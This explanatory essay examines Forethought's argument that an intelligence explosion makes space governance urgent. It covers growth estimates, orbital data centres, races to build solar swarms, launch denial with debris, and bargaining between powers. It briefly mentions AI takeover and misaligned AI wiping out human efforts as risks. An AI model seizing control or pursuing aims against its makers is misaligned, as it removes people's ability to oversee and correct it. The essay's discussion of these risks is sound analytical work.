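# Space governance before an intelligence explosion: Forethought's case and the objection that it can wait

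## What does the paper claim, and why does it expect the question of space so soon?

Space governance is the set of laws, treaties, institutions and norms that determine who may do what in space. Its founding text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and for most of the time since, the subject has occupied diplomats and a few specialist lawyers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI has made the subject urgent. They include space governance among the problems that very fast AI-driven progress would force on the world, possibly within a decade or two.

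William MacAskill is a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Fin Moorhouse is his colleague at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the world might cope with being transformed by AI. Their paper is about sixty pages long, and roughly two of those pages are about space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI does most research and total research effort grows far faster than before. Following an existing scale, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means getting an AI system to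 pursue the aims its makers or users intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper to dispute the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that alignment is the only problem that counts. On that view, humans lose control for good if alignment fails, and aligned AI can solve everything else if it succeeds.

The paper uses "grand challenge" to mean a development that forces consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions during an intelligence explosion. It lists these under ten headings, including AI takeover, new weapons, the concentration of power and the moral status of digital minds. Space governance is the sixth. Only space and digital minds get their own proposals in the recommendations, though the paper says this is not meant to rank the other challenges lower. Its concern about space is that whoever takes resources there first could turn a short technological lead into lasting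 power.

### From AI research to industry in space

The argument starts from two growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, meaning the research-relevant thinking that all running AI systems do, could grow about 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continue. That figure is the product of two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, so the same hardware could run ten times as many copies, and the stock of hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

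MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. The figure comes from dividing one annual growth rate by the other. AI effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the 4 per cent growth in human effort. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly eighty, since at these rates AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human effort about every eighteen years. Either measure supports the argument, which requires only a very large gap.

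As long as AI contributes little to research, its growth adds little to total research effort. That changes at parity, when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. From then on, the total grows at close to AI's own rate. According to the paper, parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model from growth economics to estimate that fitting a century of technical progress into ten years would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In the model, research has diminishing returns because the easy discoveries run out and people working in parallel get in one another's way. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs can grow no further and AI does not speed up its own improvement, AI research effort multiplies by five each year, or by ten million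 over the decade.

Thinking is not the only input, of course. Research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and drug trials, and more thought does little to hurry some of these. To allow for this the authors round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. The factor of ten is an assumption and not an estimate, and in fields where experiments are slow it may be too small. However, the margin is wide, because ten million is a thousand times the 10,000 they then require. (At one point they put the low end of their range at ten billion, which does not match their own table. The smaller figure is enough for the conclusion.)

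Research alone can't put anything into orbit, so the next step is what the paper calls an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Human labour has always limited industrial growth, because machines needed people to make, run and mend them. If AI can guide robots as dexterous as skilled workers, that limit would disappear, and the paper says output could then double every few years or even every few months. This step is less secure than the one before it, because the general-purpose robots of early 2025 were, by the paper's comparison, about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person.

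Energy gives industry growing at that speed a reason to leave the planet. Humans produce the equivalent of about 0.01 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. Collectors on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts would raise the supply a hundredfold. Solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much as that.

In *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a blog post summarising the paper, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) writes that anyone who would have expected humans to colonise space in the next few centuries without AI should expect it within a few decades with AI. The summary is fair, and it shows that the argument assumes AI will bring forward whatever would have happened in the coming centuries anyway. By the same argument, a reader who thinks large-scale industry in space is a thousand years away would arrive at a much later date, and one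 who thinks it will never be profitable would arrive at no date at all.

To illustrate such compression, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

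The paper argues that technology would accelerate while human deliberation and institutions would speed up much less. If everything sped up equally, only the dates would change, but this asymmetric acceleration has the same effect as slowing people down. The paper also describes a version in which the century keeps its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The history of space law illustrates the effect. The Outer Space Treaty was signed in January 1967, a little over nine years after Sputnik, the first satellite, was launched in October 1957. At ten times the pace, the diplomats would have had eleven months.

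The authors think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not before 2100, and that it could easily start in the next ten years. They also accept that AI progress could slow, and that AI could end up mattering about as much as the personal computer or the internet.

### The objection that space is remote

In December 2025, Yarrow Bouchard commented on the Effective Altruism Forum post by Bentham's Bulldog, making two points that, if right, would put the whole prospect far in the future.

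The first is that current trends do not lead to AGI. Bouchard holds that if the last five years of progress in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, continued for another ten, the result would still not be AGI, let alone an intelligence explosion. These systems need far more data than humans do to learn the same thing, which Bouchard considers a basic weakness and optimists consider room for improvement. Heavy investment is also weak evidence that AGI is coming, since virtual reality and cryptocurrency attracted a great deal of it and had modest practical success. Here Bouchard disputes the claim that AI will reach parity with human researchers, but not the claim about what would follow if it did.

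Evidence from late 2026 counts against Bouchard here, though it does not settle the matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much of the company's research can be done by its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied with the kind of work and was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

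An outside assessment supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speed-up is probably due to AI. Outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

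Later in November, METR tested publicly available models for Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept up their exponential gains but remained weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When the testers had models design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so parity in Forethought's sense has not arrived. All these results also concern research on AI itself, so they provide little evidence about chemistry and none about robots that can build factories.

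Bouchard's second point is that launching solar panels costs too much. Even if the cost of reaching orbit fell to $200 per kilogram, launching one ordinary panel would cost about $4,000, which is 10 to 30 times the retail price of a rooftop panel. SpaceX was then charging 15 to 20 times that per-kilogram price to launch on its Falcon 9 rocket. By this estimate, nobody has a reason to put power stations in space while there is room for them on the ground.

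Bouchard is disputing the last step of the timeline, from a growing industry to an industry in space. But Bouchard makes the point only "barring AGI or some other radical discontinuity in science and technology", and the timeline concerns what happens after AGI, so the calculation cannot count against MacAskill and Moorhouse. It does count against JordanStone, another participant in the thread, who had argued that industry in space might become important before AGI and cited Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan to run AI chips on satellites.

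The best test of this calculation is the orbital data centre, a group of satellites that would run AI on solar power and send only the results to Earth. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* gives the most detailed estimate, but it is also published by Forethought, so it is not independent. It puts the current cost of launch at about $1,500 per kilogram. If that fell to about $250, it finds, solar power used in orbit would cost the same as the best off-grid solar power on Earth. At about $50, it would be cheaper than every current source on the ground.

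The first of those thresholds is above the price at which Bouchard still found space hopeless. Much of the difference comes from the panel's output and design. A panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and yields three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth. That alone cuts Bouchard's ratio from between 10 and 30 to between 2 and 10. Forethought also assumes arrays like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, while Bouchard imagines launching a rooftop panel. None of this would apply to power beamed back to Earth.

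The price still has to fall sixfold, and that depends almost entirely on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, which was still in development. Forethought expects orbital data centres to hold no meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but thinks they could plausibly provide much of the new capacity in the 2030s.

Independent assessments are more sceptical. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, finds no clear technical proof of concept and doubts that anyone can cool such a facility in a vacuum. Tokos cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators, which would weigh some 480 tonnes at the panel weight Forethought assumes. This looks more like a problem of launch costs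 than a physical barrier, although nobody has yet flown radiators of that kind at that scale. The trade publication Mobility Engineering describes the basic components as mature but their use for large data centres as unproven. The solar arrays alone would have to be larger than any assembled in space by April 2026.

The consultancy BCG expects orbital data centres to become technically feasible at scale in five to ten years, but doubts that they will ever compete on cost with those on the ground. It estimates that they now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much. NSDPI (2026), a national security institute at the University of Virginia, agrees that they will stay more expensive in the near term. It adds that price may not be the deciding factor, since China is building its Three-Body Computing Constellation as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy.

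So Bouchard was probably right about the next few years and too confident about the 2030s. But mining an asteroid is much harder than putting a data centre in low orbit, and cheap launch would not by itself bring the kind of industry that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind. Their argument for that industry depends on an intelligence explosion.

### Preparing without certainty

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that preparing makes sense even if we are unsure an intelligence explosion will come. Much of the preparation requires few resources, so the world would lose little if the explosion never happened and gain a great deal if it did. Waiting for proof would be worse, because by then it would be too late to prepare. They compare preparing to buying home insurance, which has to be done before a fire starts.

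The reply is a sound answer to the objection that an intelligence explosion may never happen. Even if one is unlikely, preparing is worthwhile as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost. For space, though, the cost depends on the kind of preparation. Research and training a few experts are cheap, but a ban on owning resources from asteroids would be expensive if AI stalled and the ban kept deterring ordinary investment for decades. The paper addresses this risk by suggesting, among other options, a conditional agreement that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

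The reply does not show that space deserves effort ahead of other preparations. A large possible benefit for few resources is an equally good reason to work on pandemic defences or the legal status of digital minds, and few people can do any of this work. Preparing for space may well be worthwhile, but those people still have to choose what to work on first. To put space near the top of the list, MacAskill and Moorhouse need to show that mistakes made there would be unusually large and unusually hard to undo.

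## How could an early grab in space lock in power?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways an early move into space could give one country or company lasting power. The country or company could take so much of the Solar System's energy and material that nobody on Earth could match it, or it could settle other star systems before anyone else, though the case for this second route is much weaker.

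### Taking the Solar System

Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. (The paper says around two-billionths, which looks like a slip, since Earth's disc covers about 0.45 billionths of a sphere the size of its orbit.) Many materials that are scarce on Earth are also far more abundant in asteroids, moons and other planets. If industry kept growing, industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on Earth, and most of it might belong to whoever began first.

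An early grab in space could lock in power without a war. A company that mines an asteroid takes nothing that anyone was using, and people on Earth might grow richer by trading with it. But even as their incomes rose, their share of the world's wealth and their power to refuse the company anything could shrink towards nothing. Other countries would have no obvious moment to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse think clear rules would create one, because countries would be more likely to step in while they still could if a grab plainly broke international law. The leader would also have a physical advantage, since an industry already in space can build with what it finds there, while anyone following has to lift equipment out of Earth's gravity.

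Their historical example is Russia, which they say grew from a modest regional power in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Regimes have fallen since, but the state remains powerful, largely because of the land it inherited. The 50-fold figure fits a start in the 1460s better, since Muscovy had already grown several times over by the mid-1500s. A more serious weakness is that Russia took land from people who lived on it, so the example does not illustrate a grab that leaves nobody worse off. The land also did not make Russia dominant. Russia already held most of it when it lost the Crimean War in the 1850s to Britain and France, whose strength lay in industry. The example is good evidence that a state can keep for centuries what it took during a temporary lead, but it does little to show that such a state can then dominate everyone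 else.

### How fast a lead would grow

To dominate the rest of the world, the leader would need machines that build more machines. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how quickly such machines could build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In their scenario, the machines take Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assumed that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into launching rock into space, and that half of the rock can be made into collectors. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the machines can launch more rock. Although each batch takes five years to process and put in place, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of it goes in the last four.

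On these assumptions, the swarm doubles roughly every seven months, so the five-year wait is not its doubling time. A square kilometre of collectors can lift enough rock in a year to make more than a hundred others. Growing from one square kilometre to the 42 million billion needed to surround the Sun takes about 55 doublings over 31 years.

The model assumes complete automation, and Armstrong and Sandberg expected self-copying machines only at some point in the next few millennia. Their timetable therefore applies to this century only if an intelligence explosion speeds up the development of those machines.

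Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, built on their work in November 2025 to describe a contest in three stages. Rivals first compete for control of Earth, through the most powerful AI or through self-copying machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, for the galaxy. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth determines about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun 30 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for the galaxy. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and some 20 billion times the energy humanity now uses.

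Stone calculates that four years after income from its collectors begins to fund more of them, the leader would have about 80 times its starting collector area. A rival starting at that point would have to spend $40 billion to catch up if the leader's initial outlay was $500 million, and might not be able to build and launch that much hardware at any price. A year later, catching up would cost $75 billion.

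Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every 7.6 months. The argument is very sensitive to this doubling time, and the table shows what happens when it changes. A million-tonne starting colony would have to grow roughly 10^14-fold to reach the mass of Mercury. The leader's share is what the leader would hold if both sides started with the same amount and grew at the same rate until nothing was left to take.

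| Time to double | Time to grow 10^14-fold | Leader's share after a one-year head start | Cost of matching a $500 million start four years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 years | over 99.9% | beyond any budget |
| 7.6 months | 29 years | 75% | $40 billion |
| 1 year | 47 years | 67% | $8 billion |
| 5 years | over 230 years | 53% | $0.9 billion |

A head start hardly matters if each doubling takes five years, but it decides nearly everything if each takes a month. One critic of Stone's model accepts that a one-year gap could be decisive but concludes that there won't be one, since every country with the technology would start at once rather than fall behind. That is plausible for a gap of a year, but at one doubling a month, a head start of only three months would leave the leader with eight times as much as its rival, or 89 per cent of the total. Rivals seldom stay within three months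 of each other. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

A late starter would have better machines, an advantage the table leaves out. Suppose the rival also spends $500 million, four years late, but on collectors that double every six months, while the leader's still take 7.6 months. The rival would draw level 19 years after the leader began, long before either had finished. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep adopting the best designs.

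Stone also suggests that a leader might build in secret, passing the work off as asteroid mining and angling its very thin collectors so that telescopes on Earth could not see them. He gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and even that may be generous. Another critic points out that most of the technology needed does not exist, that the people working on it are scattered and short of money, and that catching up quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could hide. This objection is strong if the swarm is built with anything like today's technology, but weaker if AI has already done decades' worth of research.

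### Would the contest end on Earth?

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, doubts that the contest would get as far as the Sun. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* sets out the economics behind his doubt. It examines whether economic growth alone could give the country that leads in AI a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead to dominate the world completely) without that country breaking any international norm.

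Whether an early lead widens depends on the kind of growth. If both economies double every year, a leader that is one doubling ahead stays one doubling ahead. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the gap widens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which the leader's economy goes from about 20 times the size of its rival's to about 150 times in one unit of time, although both follow the same curve. Davidson suspects that Earth has enough room for this kind of growth to produce a winner before anyone needs to leave the planet.

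Humanity's energy use equals 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it could double about 13 times before matching all of that sunlight. The Sun's full output would allow another 31 doublings. Most of the room for growth is therefore in space, but the doublings on Earth come first, and with accelerating growth they could well be enough.

Stone agrees that the two dangers are much alike. But he replies that a country lagging behind on Earth could put its effort into space and overtake the leader there, since no economy on Earth could compete with a Dyson swarm. That is possible, but the leader would see the attempt and have more resources to copy it. Davidson's doubt weakens the case for working on space first because, although it doesn't make lasting dominance any less likely, it implies that rules about asteroids might come too late to prevent it.

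It is also possible that nobody will want so much energy. People who use the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use, often assume that a civilisation's energy needs grow exponentially and that it spreads across the galaxy to meet them. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) questions this view, and neither assumption has to be true of our civilisation. This is a fair criticism of long-range forecasts, but a grab needs only one country or company that wants more than the others do, and the others might then feel they had to compete.

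### Settling other stars

A mission to another star could carry a "seed" instead of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine this seed holding information and just enough machinery to start building from local material. They point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and contains what it needs to begin an oak forest. They estimate that two grams of storage as compact as DNA could hold maps of the brain connections of a million people, with room to spare.

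According to the paper, launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light, enough to send one to every reachable galaxy, would use less than a minute of the Sun's output. This is correct. A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 99 per cent of light speed, γ is 7.09, so each probe needs 5.5 × 10^17 joules and all ten billion need 5.5 × 10^27. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second, so it produces that much energy in about 14 seconds.

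Armstrong and Sandberg's one-kilogram probes have no braking rocket, and they suggest using them only for the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe will have slowed them greatly by the time they arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that probes at 99 per cent of light speed could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade, but a one-kilogram probe would fly past them. A probe that brakes with antimatter weighs five kilograms and takes nearly six times the energy. One that brakes with nuclear fusion weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80 per cent of light speed. Ten billion of these fusion probes would use about six and a half hours of the Sun's output.

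The title *Eternity in six hours* comes from a similar calculation for sending two fusion probes to each of about 760 million galaxies, allowing for energy lost in collection and launch. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the machinery that has to arrive weighs 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the six hours would become 11,400 years.

These amounts of energy are small only for someone who already controls a large part of the Sun's output. One fusion probe would need about 9 × 10^20 joules, more than humanity uses in a year. Stone makes the same point by comparing two rivals. One heads straight for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and has to rely on slow rockets, or on lasers that the other could block. The other builds a swarm around the Sun first and can later send faster probes to thousands of stars. So a race to other stars would probably begin with a race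 for the Sun, and whoever won that might be able to stop everyone else from leaving.

Arriving first would lock in power only if the settlers could hold what they reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they could, because a star system appears to be easier to defend than to attack, though they admit that they know of no canonical discussion of the question and that popular portrayals suggest the opposite. They argue that distance leaves an attacker less to gain, since trade and communication are slow, and that attacking from far away takes more resources. They mention a theory that wars between South American states have been relatively few because the terrain is hard to cross. A defender could also surround its system with dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything arriving near the speed of light.

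This is the weakest part of the argument. Slow trade and difficult terrain are reasons to expect few attacks, but they do not show that the defender would win one. Dust would stop a fast attacker, but not one that slowed down first. Stone also expects defenders to have the advantage, perhaps by five to one, but only once a system has its own swarm. He thinks attacking would probably be easier in the first twenty years or so after arrival. The paper's claim is about newly settled systems, which Stone expects to be the most exposed.

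A good defence would also protect the settlers from the people who sent them. A colony that takes years to reach and cannot be invaded has little reason to obey, so the founder's power would last only if the colony stayed loyal. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime might ensure this by keeping a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Without such a method, early settlement might fix which group's descendants hold which stars without giving anyone lasting control over those descendants.

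### Keeping rivals on the ground

A leader would not have to outgrow its rivals if it could stop them from reaching space. Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines one way to do this, which is to fill the orbits around Earth with debris. A departing rocket crosses the most crowded orbits in about eight minutes, and at today's levels debris would end roughly one mission in two million. Satellites can also collide and break up in a runaway chain known as Kessler syndrome. Moorhouse finds that, on nearly worst-case assumptions, this would destroy about one departing rocket in five and raise the cost of a successful launch by 28 per cent. That would hinder rivals but not stop them from reaching space.

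Deliberate debris could do more to block launches. In Moorhouse's model, the expected number of fatal collisions per launch, E, is 1.7 × 10^-7 times the mass of debris in kilograms, and a launch's chance of getting through is e^-E. When E is 10, a country would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that at least one succeeded. Moorhouse says this would take about 6,000 tonnes of debris, but he made a tenfold error in converting from kilograms. His formula gives about 59,000 tonnes, roughly four times the mass of everything now in orbit. At his price of $1,000 per kilogram, launching it would cost nearly $60 billion, not $6 billion. The model also assumes that all the debris is of the most damaging size and that every hit is fatal, and he expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger.

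Rockets could also carry shields. A thin outer sheet breaks up a fragment on impact and spreads its energy over a wider area, so 0.66 centimetres of aluminium behind it can stop a fragment that would otherwise take 4.6 centimetres to stop. For a rocket the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9, that means about 10 tonnes of metal instead of 75, and rocket tank walls are already about half a centimetre thick. A shield that let through only one dangerous hit in a hundred would cancel out a hundredfold increase in debris. Moorhouse concludes that the contest more likely than not "favours the escaping rockets", and correcting the tonnage strengthens his case. But he did not study more direct ways of preventing launches, such as sabotage, and he notes that a leader who simply grew faster would not need to block anyone.

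A country that did most of the world's launching might have other means of keeping rivals out. In a podcast episode that Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter published in November 2026, Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the country could then stop others from following. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking American systems, using lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack separately discusses whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. He expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it, though a later American government could decide differently.

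The value of the 99 per cent by itself again depends on doubling time. A country that could send up 99 times as much equipment as its rivals would be between six and seven doublings ahead. At Stone's rate of growth, that equals a head start of about four years. If machines in space doubled every month, it would equal less than seven months, and a rival with one small rocket and an earlier start could still win. So when growth is very fast, a large launch capacity secures a lasting lead mainly by letting its owner keep others out. The episode also covers how a lead in space could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no race takes place.

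## Why not leave it until advanced AI can help?

Even if an early grab in space could have enormous consequences, space governance could still be a poor thing to work on today. In the discussion under the post by Bentham's Bulldog, Bouchard also used the paper's own forecast to argue that this work can wait. Suppose AGI arrives in ten years and each decade after that brings a century of progress. Ten years of work on space governance before AGI would then achieve what one year of work could achieve afterwards, so if everyone waited, the world would have its rules in year 11 instead of year 10.

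That looks like a small loss, because the people who would have spent a decade on space could spend it on alignment, which can't wait. Bouchard also considers the reply that AI might not be fit for the job. It might lack the capabilities, or it might be untrustworthy, which is an alignment problem, but either way people should be working on the AI. Bouchard asks why people should choose space over drought-resistant crops or copyright reform, which could wait for AGI just as well. Bouchard doubts that AGI is near, but in this objection accepts the whole forecast and disputes only the advice that MacAskill and Moorhouse draw from it.

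Bouchard makes one possible exception, for the moral status of AI systems, because people might mistreat conscious AIs before the year was up. That is a fair reason for an exception, and it might apply to space too, because industry there would grow about 4,000-fold in a year if it doubled every month. But that industry would have to exist first. According to the paper, an intelligence explosion is likely to come before an industrial one, so a year would probably pass after AGI before anyone could take much of the Solar System. If the world could make good rules in that year, Bouchard would be right.

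A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had earlier raised a similar objection to *Space governance* (Moorhouse, 2022), which made the case for working on the subject. The reader argued that AGI would make most of the work obsolete, because misaligned AI would wipe it out along with everything else and aligned AI might overtake sixty years of human effort in about five. The reader's one possible exception was getting people to care about more than their own interests. Moorhouse largely agreed. He did not expect much early research or precedent-setting to survive, and he was less keen on long-term space governance than on alignment. But he thought that anyone certain that none of it would survive should be just as pessimistic about every other attempt to improve governance.

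80,000 Hours' updated *Space governance*, written for people choosing careers, lists the risk that later decisions will cancel out early efforts as a main argument against the field, and adds that advanced AI makes this especially likely. Carson Ezell of the Space Futures Initiative, a research project on humanity's long-term future in space, granted that specific rules made before AGI may well matter little, but still expected parts of a framework to survive and the values of the leading space powers to become very important.

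### What the paper would leave for later

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse had already answered the general objection that everything except alignment can wait. They accept much of it. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, there is little point in spending more on searching for drug candidates by hand, because that would help only until the AI arrived. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, beyond training a few experts, because it will probably come late in the explosion.

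Large-scale industry in space would come late too. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it differently because they think some chances to influence it will disappear before superintelligence can help. One reason is that early agreements set precedents. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, and they expected governments to reach major new agreements by around 2027, which might last just as long. 80,000 Hours cites the United States Constitution, which has survived while the country's population grew more than 100-fold.

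Both examples are precedents that lasted, so they don't show how often precedents last. The treaty was also barely tested, because for most of that time nobody could mine an asteroid and so nobody had much reason to break a rule about it. Early rules are wasted effort if they don't last, but 80,000 Hours warns that rules written now could lock in something worse than people would have designed later. The argument from precedent therefore works best for simple rules that would be hard to get badly wrong. It is also much stronger when governments are about to set a precedent anyway, because waiting for AI would then leave the decision to whoever takes part in the negotiations.

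### Would diplomacy speed up too?

Bouchard's single year depends on diplomacy speeding up as much as technology does, but the paper's premise of asymmetric acceleration is that it would not. Suppose, for illustration, that technology moves ten times as fast as it does today and diplomacy twice as fast. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate today would take five, and fifty years' worth of new technology, at today's pace, would arrive during the talks. In general, if technology speeds up by a factor *a* and diplomacy by a factor *b*, T × *a*/*b* years' worth of technology would arrive during a negotiation that takes T years today. If *a* and *b* are equal, as Bouchard assumes, diplomats are no worse off than they are now.

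Research and drafting would take up some of the ten years, and AI could speed them up much more than bargaining. If they were half of the work and went ten times as fast, they would take six months, and the five years of bargaining would shrink to two and a half. Thirty years' worth of technological progress would still happen in the three years before anyone signed.

Institutions have delays that faster thinking does not remove. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may be why a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They add that political leaders who remain in charge after superintelligence will rely on what they already know, and may not learn fast enough if they start only then.

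However, the paper also gives a reason to think that diplomacy could speed up a great deal. It describes hypothetical AI delegates that rivals could trust with their secrets, because the delegates would report only the agreed terms and forget everything else. If governments used them, talks that now take years might take weeks. The twofold figure is a guess, as any figure would be, but Bouchard's year is close to the best case. It makes sense to start with the work that AI can speed up least, such as building trust between governments and training officials, and to leave theories about the ideal way to share out the galaxy until later. On the illustrative figures, each year of bargaining finished before AGI would save six months afterwards, and five years' worth of technological progress would happen in those six months.

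### Bargaining before anyone has won

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a phrase best known from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. In the paper's example, the United States and China agree that the winner of their race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country that had already won would have no reason to share, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that beforehand it would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

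Whether a country would accept a guaranteed share depends on how much it values having more. Suppose, for example, that it values any share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that each increase is worth less than the one before. A guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.20. A country with that chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 4 per cent, because √0.04 is 0.20. A rival with the same values and an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept anything above 64 per cent, which leaves 32 per cent to bargain over.

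If a country's utility is linear in resources, the guaranteed 20 per cent and the gamble are both worth 0.20, so it gains nothing from the deal. It might still sign for 30 per cent, and a more cautious rival could give up that much and still prefer the deal to the gamble. But if both sides have linear utility, no bargain can benefit both, and a leader who wants total control for its own sake will not accept any share.

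In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that some agreements are like insurance in that they have to be made before the outcome is known. He is responding to the widely held view that the world should put off lasting agreements until it knows more about life after an intelligence explosion and has had time to reflect.

In his model, two great powers compete for a decisive strategic advantage. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both value resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each side values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, but they could have 5,000 each by sharing. As one side becomes more likely to win, the range of splits that both would accept shrinks.

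| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will give one side or the other a 90 per cent chance. Waiting would cut the share left to bargain over from 98 to 60 per cent. Moorhouse proves that waiting shrinks that share on average, whatever the starting odds, as long as both sides agree on the odds and revise them rationally.

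Governments often disagree about their odds of winning, but in the model they can still reach a deal even if both are very overconfident. If each side believed it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would accept no less than about 40 per cent, so an even split would still satisfy both. An even split would fail only if one side was more than about 92 per cent sure of winning. With the square-root values used above, that limit would fall to 71 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how cautious the two sides are.

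It would be harder to make the two powers keep the deal. A country that could take everything by breaking its word would have little to fear from sanctions. Moorhouse suggests that the powers could grow in step, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or that they could jointly build an AI-controlled force to punish cheating. He is more hopeful than not that something would work, though he considers deals between great powers the least tractable kind he discusses. The best tools for enforcement would come from advanced AI, but by the time they were ready it might be clear who was winning, so there may be only a short period when a deal is both attractive and enforceable. This is a good reason to work out terms now, though it also makes it doubtful that anyone could sign them yet.

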